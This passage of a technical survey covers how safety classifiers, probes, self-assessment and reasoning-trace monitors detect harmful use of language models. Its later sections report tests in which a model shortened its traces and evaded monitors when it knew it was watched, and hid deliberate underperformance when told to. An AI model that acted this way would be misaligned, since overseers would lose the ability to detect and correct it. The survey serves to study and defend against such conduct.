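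Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade that used a probe and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They measured error as a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for harmless prompts. The error bars are wide. In another setting, the cascade still did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

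Long prompts were the main obstacle. A simple probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage can disappear in a long document. If 20 tokens score 5 and 9,980 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless document. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest score:

*f*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> (*v<sub>h</sub>* · *y<sub>j</sub>*)

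where *y<sub>j</sub>* is a processed version of the activations at token *j*, and each *v<sub>h</sub>* is a learned direction that picks out one kind of evidence. In the example, a probe with a single direction would score 5, however long the document. The probe they selected for the main comparison is a compromise, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Either design lets developers train on short prompts and use the probe on long ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

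These probes informed the ones Google now uses in Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes also have the limits of any input classifier, and Kramár and colleagues leave output probes to future work.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Anthropic also uses a slower form of joint judgement, in which the guarded model classifies its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then outputs whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little compute because the model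 has already processed the conversation and kept the intermediate results, so it only has to read the instruction and write a few tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the other classifier, not recall in the usual sense, because a harmful conversation that both missed does not count against self-assessment, and one that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive. Cases of the second kind do occur, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

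When harmful conversations are rare, a false-positive rate of 1% would make most flags false alarms. That would be too many for a system that blocks conversations, but Business Today reports that self-assessment flags them for offline review, while separate real-time safeguards block them. The priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases, where agreement with the stronger classifier is also highest.

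Reviewing conversations after the fact can still stop a customer from continuing misuse. According to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, self-assessment identified more than 100,000 incidents of child sexual abuse material or related abuse linked to one customer in August, and Anthropic informed the authorities. The report also describes a test in which researchers left certain examples of fraud and cyberattacks out of the training data, and Claude still detected 90% of those threats.

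Prothom Alo reports that self-assessment adds under 2% more computation, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards. The 24% figure matches the 2025 system. Anthropic reports roughly 1% for its newer cascade, so self-assessment does not clearly use less computation than the blocking system Anthropic had already developed. Its advantages are that it covers a wider range of harms and, according to Zhang and colleagues, improves whenever the guarded model does.

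Using the guarded model as the classifier also brings back the problem of overlapping errors. If a jailbreak leads Claude to treat a request as legitimate, Claude may also judge the conversation safe. The later instruction gives Claude another chance to notice the harm, because it can now read its own answer and has a different question to consider. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that self-assessment may still miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around it.

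### Why the labels stay separate

Anthropic's two systems both read the whole exchange, but they look for different things. Suppose a user asks for malware and Claude refuses. Self-assessment should flag the conversation because the request was harmful, and record the refusal. Cunningham and colleagues' tests count the same exchange as a successful defence because no harmful information reached the user. Failing to flag it would be an error in self-assessment but not in those tests, so the 78% from one system cannot be compared with results from the other.

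An operator who records only one verdict per exchange also loses information about the guarded model. Suppose the exchange classifier stops 50 conversations in each of two weeks. In the first week it stops 45 of them at the prompt, and in the second it stops 45 in the middle of an answer. The totals are the same, but in the second week the guarded model began to comply with many more requests that it should have refused. The exchange classifier already scores the prompt before the answer starts, so the operator can save that score without running the classifier again. The operator can also record where the system stopped the answer and whether the model refused.

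Developers need the same separation when they test an exchange classifier. A classifier that ignored the responses completely could still have high overall recall on a test set made mostly of blatant requests. To check whether it uses both the prompt and the response, developers need exchanges that pair the same prompt with harmless and harmful responses, and the same response with harmless and harmful prompts. Each exchange needs separate labels for the request, the refusal and the response.

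## Whether a classifier should reason before its verdict

Most of the classifiers described so far output a score or a label directly. Some newer ones write a rationale first, often a few hundred tokens long, because step-by-step reasoning helps language models with mathematics and might help them judge harm too. The rationale makes every check slower and more expensive, so it is only worthwhile if it improves the verdict or is useful to someone who reads it.

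### How a classifier learns to write a rationale

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, took four public datasets that had labels but no explanations. They showed GPT-4o each item with its correct labels and asked it to write the reasoning that leads to them. This gave them 127,544 examples, with three or four steps each on average. They then trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in two stages.

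1. In fine-tuning, the model learns to write the rationale *R* and then the labels *Y* for an input *X* (the prompt and the response). The loss is −log *P*(*R*, *Y* | *X*).
2. In preference training, the fine-tuned model judges each item several times, with some randomness. If it is right on some attempts and wrong on others, the item is probably close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Training then makes a correct attempt, including its rationale, more likely relative to an incorrect one. Items with mostly wrong attempts get up to 20% more weight, and items with mostly right attempts up to 20% less.

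The largest version averaged an F1 of 84.1 across prompt harm, response harm and refusal, compared with 82.0 for WildGuard. It generated about 260 tokens per check, compared with 17 for a version trained only on labels. The average time per check rose much less, from 14 to 36 milliseconds, probably because the server handled many checks at once.

### Explanations and policies supplied at run time

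An operator who has to review or justify a block can read the rationale. Liu and colleagues also showed rationales to three annotators, who relabelled the items on which GuardReasoner's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. With the corrected labels, the largest GuardReasoner model's F1 on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while Llama Guard 3's rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. The procedure favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators reviewed only its apparent errors. A well-written rationale can also persuade people that a wrong verdict is right.

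Rationales may be more valuable when the policy is new to the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight classifiers that take a written policy and a text, and reason about how the policy applies. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, use it without collecting examples, and revise it without retraining the classifier. OpenAI recommends this approach for fast-changing harms, nuanced subjects, and risks with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, when speed is not the priority. *RSafe* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a reasoning classifier, and its developers also expect reasoning to help with new categories of harm, as well as with attacks.

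OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests classifiers on several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the verdict under every policy is right. The larger classifier scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the company's internal version. These scores look low partly because the criterion is strict. If a classifier were 86% accurate on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

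Both models reason, so the rise from 32.5% to 46.3% measures the value of extra training, not of reasoning. OpenAI does not report scores for the same classifier with reasoning switched off, but says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI also warns that the rationales can contain made-up content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the classifier was given. An auditor may spot a rationale that cites a non-existent rule, but a sensible rationale doesn't guarantee that the classifier reached its verdict by that reasoning.

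### Removing only the rationale

Testing whether rationales improve accuracy requires classifiers that differ only in their use of rationales. Liu and colleagues trained label-only versions for this comparison and credit rationales with a gain of 6.3 F1 points in the 1-billion-parameter model. That gain is hard to interpret given the scores for each task.

| Training of the 1B model | F1 on prompt harm | F1 on response harm | F1 on refusal |
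|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard's data | 63.0 | 72.1 | 88.0 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 70.7 | 78.0 | 68.1 |
| Rationales and labels, all four datasets | 78.6 | 78.5 | 86.0 |

(The table's averages give a gain of 8.7, but the published average for the middle row doesn't match its three scores.) Rationales added only half a point on responses. The largest gain was on refusal, but the extra datasets had lowered the label-only model's score there by 20 points, and rationales did not quite make up the loss. The label-only model with 8 billion parameters did worse on average than the one with 1 billion. These comparison models probably had some problem besides the lack of rationales.

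Na ran a more controlled test, training two copies of Llama-3.2-1B on GuardReasoner's public training data with the same optimiser and schedule. One copy learned to write GPT-4o's rationales and then the labels, while the other learned only the labels. Over three training runs, the average F1 was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. The label-only score is nearly seven points above the average that Liu and colleagues published for their label-only model, which supports the suspicion that their baseline was weak.

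Both copies were trained for only one pass over the data, and learning to write good rationales may take longer than learning labels. But the released GuardReasoner-1B, which had three passes and preference training, scored 82.05 in Na's tests. The full recipe therefore gained at most 0.63 points over a label-only run that used much less compute.

Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text in both directions and outputs its labels in one pass, without generating any text. LeanGuard scored 82.90, slightly above GuardReasoner's 1B and 3B versions. This shows that a small classifier without rationales is good enough for these benchmarks. It does not show that rationales do harm, because LeanGuard also has a different architecture and newer pretraining. LeanGuard still scored 82.16 with 10% of its training labels corrupted, but Na did not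 train a reasoning classifier on corrupted labels, so it is unclear which kind is less affected by them.

A later paper, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), compares classifiers on responses to prompts that may include images. It introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter classifier that writes no rationale. ResponseGuard's average F1 on responses was 77.31, against 76.56 for a 3-billion-parameter reasoning classifier. The average gives larger test sets more weight, and ResponseGuard led on the two largest text sets, while the reasoning classifier led by 0.7 to 2.4 points on the three smaller ones. If all six response sets counted equally, the two classifiers would be practically tied, at 79.70 and 79.63.

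On prompts, the reasoning classifier scored 78.71 and the other classifier scored 75.91. Most of that lead came from images, and on text alone it was about one point. Na acknowledges that this is not a controlled test of the rationale's effect, because the two classifiers have different base models.

The difference in speed was much clearer. On a single GPU, the reasoning classifier typically took about 10 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds. A service that checks an answer after every sentence could not wait 10 seconds each time. But frequent checks can also interrupt harmless answers. At the threshold Na used for streaming, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but it interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

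### New information and easier computation

Part of the explanation for the missing gain is the earlier point that a rationale adds no information about the label, or *I*(*Y*; *R* | *X*) = 0. This half of the argument is a theorem. In use, a classifier writes its rationale *r* from the input *x*, plus some random choices, without access to the true label *y*. So *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*) = *P*(*r* | *x*), and Bayes' rule gives

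*P*(*y* | *x*, *r*) = *P*(*r* | *x*, *y*) *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*r* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*).

A classifier that already made the best possible use of the input therefore could not improve by writing a rationale.

Real classifiers fall short of that, so writing a rationale first could still help them compute the label, just as writing out the steps helps a person multiply 47 by 36, but we can only find out whether it does by measuring.

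Na found that when the classifier wrote new rationales for the same input, the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. A linear probe of the classifier's internal state also gave an average confidence of harm of about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the verdict. Na concludes that the classifier has mostly settled on a verdict before it writes, and that the rationale justifies this verdict rather than correcting it. In the same test with new rationales, the reasoning classifier for images and text changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

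These measurements are weaker evidence than the comparison of the two trained copies. Resampling shows that the verdict rarely depends on which rationale the classifier writes, but it doesn't show that the verdict would be the same without a rationale. If every rationale corrected the same initial mistake, the verdict would not change across resamples. The average score can also stay flat while individual scores rise and fall.

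Rationales can change many verdicts. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama model's verdicts with and without a rationale. Without one, the model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items. When it wrote a rationale, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 safe items it had previously passed. Na's claim that the rationale is only a justification may therefore be too strong, at least for some models. The finding that a classifier trained without rationales does equally well on these benchmarks doesn't depend on that claim.

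### Recall at a strict threshold

F1 scores usually come from a classifier's default threshold, which may produce more false positives than a service can accept. When Na limited false positives to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning classifier caught 10.1%. The two classifiers are different kinds of model, so the gap could have several causes.

Chegini and colleagues provide a closer comparison by running each model with and without a rationale. In both cases they took the score from the probabilities of the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" in the verdict. For the runs without a rationale, they inserted an empty reasoning section so that models that reason by default would go straight to the verdict. The first row below is Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data, and the last three rows are large reasoning models with no safety-specific fine-tuning.

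| Model | Accuracy with rationale | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with rationale | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

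Writing a rationale hardly changed the large reasoning models' accuracy at the default threshold, but it cut their recall at the strict threshold by two fifths to three quarters. These models are much larger than the ones Na trained, so the problem also affects large classifiers.

In the first row, the rationale appears to improve accuracy by nearly four points, an improvement Na's test did not find. The model in that row had learned to write a rationale before every verdict, and its default threshold may have been poorly suited to verdicts without one. The chance that a harmful item scores higher than a harmless one does not depend on a threshold. It was 0.884 without a rationale and 0.855 with one, so the model ranked items better without a rationale.

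Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. In one example, the classifier gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe before writing its rationale and 99% by the end. If harmful items still ranked above harmless ones, the operator could correct for extreme scores by raising the threshold. This fails when wrong verdicts score as high as right ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 harmless items tie with most of the harmful ones at the top score. Any threshold then flags either all the tied items, for a false-positive rate of at least 8%, or none of them, which misses most of the harmful items. The reasoning classifier compared with ResponseGuard gave 99.8% of its scores at zero or one.

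GuardReasoner's training data may contribute. GPT-4o was given the correct label when it wrote each rationale, so in training the rationale always pointed to the right answer. The classifier could learn to give a confident verdict whenever its rationale reached a conclusion. In use, it writes the rationale without the label, and the conclusion can be wrong. The Llama rows fit this account, since the gap in recall was 2.3 points before fine-tuning and 26.2 after. The training data can't be the whole explanation, because the large reasoning models weren't trained on it.

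Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't solve the problem. When QwQ-32B did this, its recall at 1% false positives was zero on several test sets, because the numbers were too coarse to set such a strict threshold. Instructing the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain worked better. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with a rationale from 21.5% to 40.1%, but the model still generally did better without a rationale.

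### Policies that should reward reasoning

Na's controlled result covers small models, one way of training them to reason, and benchmarks that mostly need a single judgement about a short text. These benchmarks are simple enough that a rationale can add little. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B using only the first 512 tokens of each input, and a score from a single direction in LeanGuard's internal representation ranked a harmful item above a harmless one about 93% of the time.

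A policy could require the classifier to calculate or combine facts. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must not recommend more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day. "Two 500 mg tablets every six hours" is within the limit, but "two 500 mg tablets every three hours" comes to 8 grams. The sentences differ by one word and neither sounds alarming, so the classifier has to work out the daily dose. If the limit also depends on the patient's age and other medicines, it has to combine several facts and perhaps look some up. Na expects rationales to help with such rules, and suggests in the ResponseGuard study that they may also help with prompts whose intent is ambiguous.

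Chegini and colleagues have some evidence that the benefit of a rationale depends heavily on the kind of question, from a related task in which a model checks whether a document supports an answer. A rationale raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 54.7% to 80.4% on DROP, a test that requires reasoning across a paragraph, and from 60.2% to 89.5% on questions about company finances. On questions about COVID-19, it raised recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. But it lowered accuracy on two of the six test sets, and average recall at 1% false positives was higher without it.

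Operators can combine the two methods. Averaging the scores with and without a rationale raised recall on the COVID-19 questions to 79.2%, better than either alone, but every item has to be checked twice. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI instead uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to select the content that Safety Reasoner reviews. Even with such measures, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some of the company's recent launches.

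A reasoning classifier with poor recall at a strict threshold could be useful as the second step of a cascade. Without a rationale, the fine-tuned Llama model catches 62.6% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 5%. With a rationale and its default threshold, it catches 76.9% but wrongly flags 15.3% of harmless items. If the errors were independent, blocking only what both checks flag would catch about 48% of harmful items at a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The check without a rationale catches 40% on its own at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both checks use the same model, so their errors certainly overlap, and an operator would have to measure the combination before relying on it.

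## Reading the guarded model's reasoning for harmful content

The guarded model's reasoning trace, unlike a classifier's rationale, can contain new evidence. Whether reading the trace helps depends on what the classifier has to judge.

### What a trace adds to each judgement

Let *X* be the prompt, *T* the trace and *R* the response. If the classifier has to decide whether the request is harmful, the trace adds no information about the label:

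*I*(*Y*<sub>REQ</sub>; *T* | *X*) = 0

As with rationales, the reason is that the guarded model writes the trace without access to the label. The trace can still make the label easier to predict. For example, a user might ask in regional slang how to sell chalk tablets as heart medicine. A small classifier may not know the slang, but it can recognise the request if the trace opens by restating it in plain English.

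The equation assumes that the classifier and the guarded model receive the same input. If the operator shows the classifier only the latest message, the trace may reveal something from earlier turns, but showing it the whole conversation would be more reliable.

Judging a finished response is similar. If the prompt and the response together settle the label, then

*I*(*Y*<sub>RESP</sub>; *T* | *X*, *R*) = 0

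Anthropic's testers persuaded a model to call chemicals by harmless names. A reasoning trace that listed these code words would have made the answer easier to judge, but the prompt that set up the code also contained them.

The trace can add information while the response is still unfinished. If *R*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the part written so far, then

*I*(*Y*<sub>RESP</sub>; *T* | *X*, *R*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>) can be greater than 0.

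Suppose an operator sends one borderline prompt to a model 1,000 times, and 300 of the responses are harmful. Each reasoning trace ends with a plan to help or decline, and the response usually matches the plan.

| Plan in the trace | Runs | Harmful responses | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| Decline | 700 | 30 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

An input classifier must give all 1,000 runs the same score because they share a prompt. A classifier that also reads the trace can separate the runs with a 90% risk from those with a 4% risk before the response begins. This reduces the uncertainty about the label, measured as entropy, from 0.88 bits to 0.32.

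Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, write the same relationship as a sum over all the traces that the model might produce:

*P*(*R* | *X*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> *P*(*R* | *T*, *X*) · *P*(*T* | *X*)

The prompt alone gives only this average, but the trace of a particular run identifies one term, *P*(*R* | *T*, *X*), which may be far from the average.

A trace can also help show what the model was trying to do, even after it has acted. If the payment agent sends money to the wrong account, its trace may show whether it misread a digit or followed instructions in a stranger's email. The payment is the same either way, but the operator would need to fix a different problem in each case.

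### The trace as harmful text

A trace can also be harmful itself. In its trace, a model might work out how to build a weapon, then notice the danger and refuse in its answer. A user who can read the trace still gets the instructions. So an operator who displays traces needs to score them for harmful content and label them separately from the responses.

Li and colleagues label each trace "safe", "potentially harmful" or "harmful". Safe traces address harmless questions or reject harmful ones. Potentially harmful traces hint at a harmful method without the details needed to carry it out, and harmful traces contain usable instructions. An operator can choose whether to block potentially harmful traces.

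Before building their dataset, Li and colleagues tested existing classifiers on 800 prompt-answer pairs and 800 prompt-trace pairs from four reasoning models. Three experts labelled the pairs, and about half of each set was unsafe. The table gives F1 on answers, then on traces, for three of the models.

| Classifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 36.4 → 13.0 | 37.0 → 15.9 | 42.1 → 6.9 |
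| Llama Guard 2 | 41.9 → 11.3 | 39.0 → 37.3 | 48.5 → 36.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 29.5 → 13.1 | 29.7 → 29.5 | 56.9 → 44.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 45.3 → 23.0 | 34.9 → 18.9 | 44.7 → 29.3 |
| WildGuard | 53.9 → 21.4 | 65.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 53.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 21.3 → 3.5 | 43.6 → 37.1 | 57.9 → 52.3 |

All 18 F1 scores fall, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. Given the overall balance of the two sets, the base rate is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the balance may have differed for individual models, which would affect their scores.

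The scores on traces imply that the classifiers missed many harmful traces. If half of Grok-3's traces were harmful, Llama Guard 4's F1 of 29.3 would mean that it caught only 17% to 21% of the harmful ones, assuming its flags were at least as accurate as random ones. With the same share of harmful traces, flagging every trace would have produced an F1 of 66.7, higher than any of the classifiers achieved.

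Li and colleagues think that a safe conclusion often makes these classifiers overlook harmful steps in the middle of a trace. Developers trained the classifiers on questions and answers, which are much shorter and more consistent than traces. In a trace, a model may propose a dangerous method, reject it, return to it and then decide to refuse. A classifier that treats the trace as one long answer could give the refusal too much weight.

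Classifiers detect harmful reasoning much better when they are trained on traces. Li and colleagues collected 7,000 prompt-trace pairs for training. Three language models labelled the pairs by majority vote, and human experts settled the cases with no majority. Li and colleagues then trained small classifiers, first on the pairs where all three models agreed, then on those where they disagreed. Their 3-billion-parameter classifier reached an F1 of 91.8 on 2,200 human-labelled test pairs, compared with about 76 for GPT-4o and about 56 for Llama Guard 4.

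The comparison favours the new classifier, because its training data used the same definitions of harm as the test. But 1,600 of the test pairs came from prompt collections or models that it had not seen in training, so it did not succeed just by memorising one model's style. The results also depend heavily on which traces are in the test. Llama Guard 4 scored between 19 and 29 in the pilot and 56 in the full test, which added traces from four open-weight models.

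### Sentence by sentence

A single label for a whole trace doesn't show where the harm began. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels the role of each of the 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces that are marked as harmful or potentially harmful in Li and colleagues' dataset.

Ten of the 16 labels are for harmful sentences, such as those that override a refusal, invent an innocent motive for the user, provide dangerous knowledge, or suggest how to avoid detection. Three are for sentences that resist the harm, for example by proposing a safe alternative, and three are for neutral sentences. About 69% of the sentences are harmful, 8.5% resist harm and 22.6% are neutral.

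Kakkar and colleagues tested detectors on all 16 labels and then on merged groups. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Linear probes of the models' activations scored above 0.85 when the only choice was harmful or safe, but between 0.46 and 0.50 with all 16 labels. On the 16-label task, the best general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.56, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had trained on the data scored 0.64.

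Part of this drop is expected, since choosing among 16 labels is harder than choosing between two. The linear probes picked the right label for 62% to 67% of sentences, and had it among their top five for at least 97%. Operators who want to know why the model's refusal failed need all 16 labels, and current detectors are much less reliable at choosing the right one than at telling whether a sentence is harmful.

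Some of the labels also depend on later text. Kakkar and colleagues give the example "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution", which is a real warning if a refusal follows but a superficial disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. A classifier that reads the trace as the model writes it can't always distinguish the two. The detectors in these tests classified each sentence separately, so classifiers that use the surrounding text might do better.

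In about 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, none of the five sentences before it resisted the harm, overrode a refusal or justified helping. The model just started on the task, so the data don't support waiting for it to argue itself out of a refusal. A classifier could still catch the harmful sentence before the answer began, but it would often get no earlier warning.

People labelled only 691 of the sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset. The two sets have a similar mix of labels, but that doesn't show that Claude labelled individual sentences correctly. Every trace in the dataset came from the harmful or potentially harmful group, so the results don't show how often a detector would flag a harmless trace.

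### Predicting the answer from activations

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before the guarded model wrote its response, whether that response would be harmful. They tested seven open-weight reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The predictions came either from other language models that read the reasoning trace or from a probe that used the guarded model's activations throughout the prompt and the trace.

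They trained one kind of probe on labelled text placed in a fixed template, which takes little compute because the guarded model doesn't have to generate any traces. They trained another kind on the guarded model's own runs. The figures below are the percentage chance that a run with a harmful response scores higher than a run with a harmless one, so guessing would give 50.

| Guarded model | Best of three LLMs reading the trace | Probe trained on templates | Probe trained on the model's own runs |
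|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.3 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.3 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.8 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 75.0 | 86.2 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.1 | 81.7 | 93.4 |

The probes did better in every row, although the margins of error for the larger Gemma model are about eight points in the first two columns. The probes were also trained for this task and had access to the prompt's activations, so reading activations instead of text isn't the only reason for the gap. The scores also don't measure how much the trace contributed, since a probe can often recognise a harmful prompt before the trace begins.

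Better evidence that the trace adds something comes from how the scores change over time. At each token *t*, the probe keeps the highest value so far of every feature it computes:

*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = max<sub>1≤*i*≤*t*</sub> *z*<sub>*i*</sub>

It then turns these features into a probability of harm. This score can fall, unlike the score under the cumulative maximum in Anthropic's output classifier, because the maximum here applies to the features, and a rise in some of them lowers the probability of harm. In runs that ended with a safe response, the average score dropped as the model moved from reading the prompt to writing the trace. The score followed a different pattern in runs that ended with a harmful response.

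Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of this sequence, including its trend, peaks and volatility. It helped most where the first probe did badly on unfamiliar data. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score on one unfamiliar test set rose from 30.7 to 80.2. But a score of 30.7 means the first probe ranked most pairs backwards, so reversing its output would have raised the score to 69.3. On Qwen3 4B, where the first probe already scored 87.5 on the same data, the second classifier didn't help.

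The trace and the response did not match in 3% to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The paper describes these cases in one place as harmful responses after safe traces and in another as mismatches in either direction, so it is unclear which of the two the range measures. Some apparent mismatches may also be labelling errors, because the response labels came from WildGuard.

In a hypothetical case of a safe trace with a harmful response, a model plans to explain a poison's history without practical detail, then includes the dose in its answer. A classifier that read only the trace's text would have no reason to flag it. The probes caught about 40% of the mismatched cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, with or without the shape of the sequence, so activations can reveal some of the harm that the trace's text leaves out.

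### The same behaviour with and without the trace

To measure what the trace contributes, researchers can show a monitor different parts of the same run. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) does this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour. For this report, the most important property is whether the behaviour is unsafe.

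The evaluations are of three types:

- Some change one thing in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Others use tasks with few possible solutions and ask which steps the model took.
- The rest ask the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

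The score, called g-mean<sup>2</sup>, is the recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor does not flag. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 4% would score 0.80 × 0.96, or 0.77. One that flagged everything would score zero. Unlike precision or F1, the score does not depend on the base rate.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. Longer traces also made models easier to monitor. Because the monitors judged the same behaviour, the difference is good evidence that the trace helps monitors determine what a model did and why. These evaluations did not test whether traces improve the detection of harmful requests in a chatbot.

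OpenAI also tried asking the model a question after it had finished, such as whether it had done something "sketchy". Monitoring improved more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question than when it could read only the reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, but they suggest a possible addition to Anthropic's self-assessment, which also questions the model after its response.

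### When the trace leaves out the reason

The main objection to relying on traces is that they may not faithfully reflect what drives the model's behaviour. A model can reach an answer for one reason and write down another. It might also learn to keep incriminating text out of the trace.

In 2025, OpenAI examined two large training runs and found little sign that its reinforcement learning was making models harder to monitor. In separate work, OpenAI found that models struggled to deliberately shape their reasoning traces, even when told that someone was monitoring them.

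OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, under ordinary conditions, Astra scored lower than Sol at most trace lengths when monitors read only the trace. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that left out the evidence a monitor needed, and some were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. In one set of health questions, however, an inserted cue changed Astra's answers while its trace gave reasons that appeared unrelated to the cue. This is a direct example of unfaithfulness, and longer traces didn't solve it.

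Monitors that read only the models' actions did better with Astra than with Sol. In some tests, this was because Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. A higher monitorability score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more honest.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade monitors on purpose. When the model knew that a monitor was reading its trace, it wrote less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks on a decoy system, even though nobody had told it to evade detection. A monitor that could read both the trace and the actions caught every successful attack. In a sabotage test, monitors that could read the actions also did much better than one that could read only the trace. These results reverse the usual advantage of traces over actions and suggest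 that a system meant to catch deliberate evasion should never rely on the trace alone.

Even a monitor that reads the full run can miss deliberate errors. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning trace caught under 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reads the full run, caught almost none from either model. When a model deliberately answers a multiple-choice question wrong, it leaves little evidence outside its reasoning.

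The best reply to the faithfulness objection is that difficult tasks force a model to reason in writing. OpenAI asked models, including Astra, to secretly solve hard mathematics problems during ordinary programming work. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read the whole run detected this every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

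This argument gets weaker as models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a reasoning trace, Astra could solve competition problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes about half the time, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

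Many of OpenAI's results come from tests in which it told the model to misbehave or evade detection. These results show what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it does so in use. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. Even so, in a system card passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if future models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it would probably soon have much less confidence that its current systems can detect many forms of misaligned behaviour.

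A harmful plan in a reasoning trace is a good reason to check the run, even if the model might not follow the plan. A clean trace is weak evidence of safety because the model may have left harmful reasoning out of it, so an operator shouldn't use a clean trace to cancel a warning from another classifier.

### What OpenAI's monitoring reads

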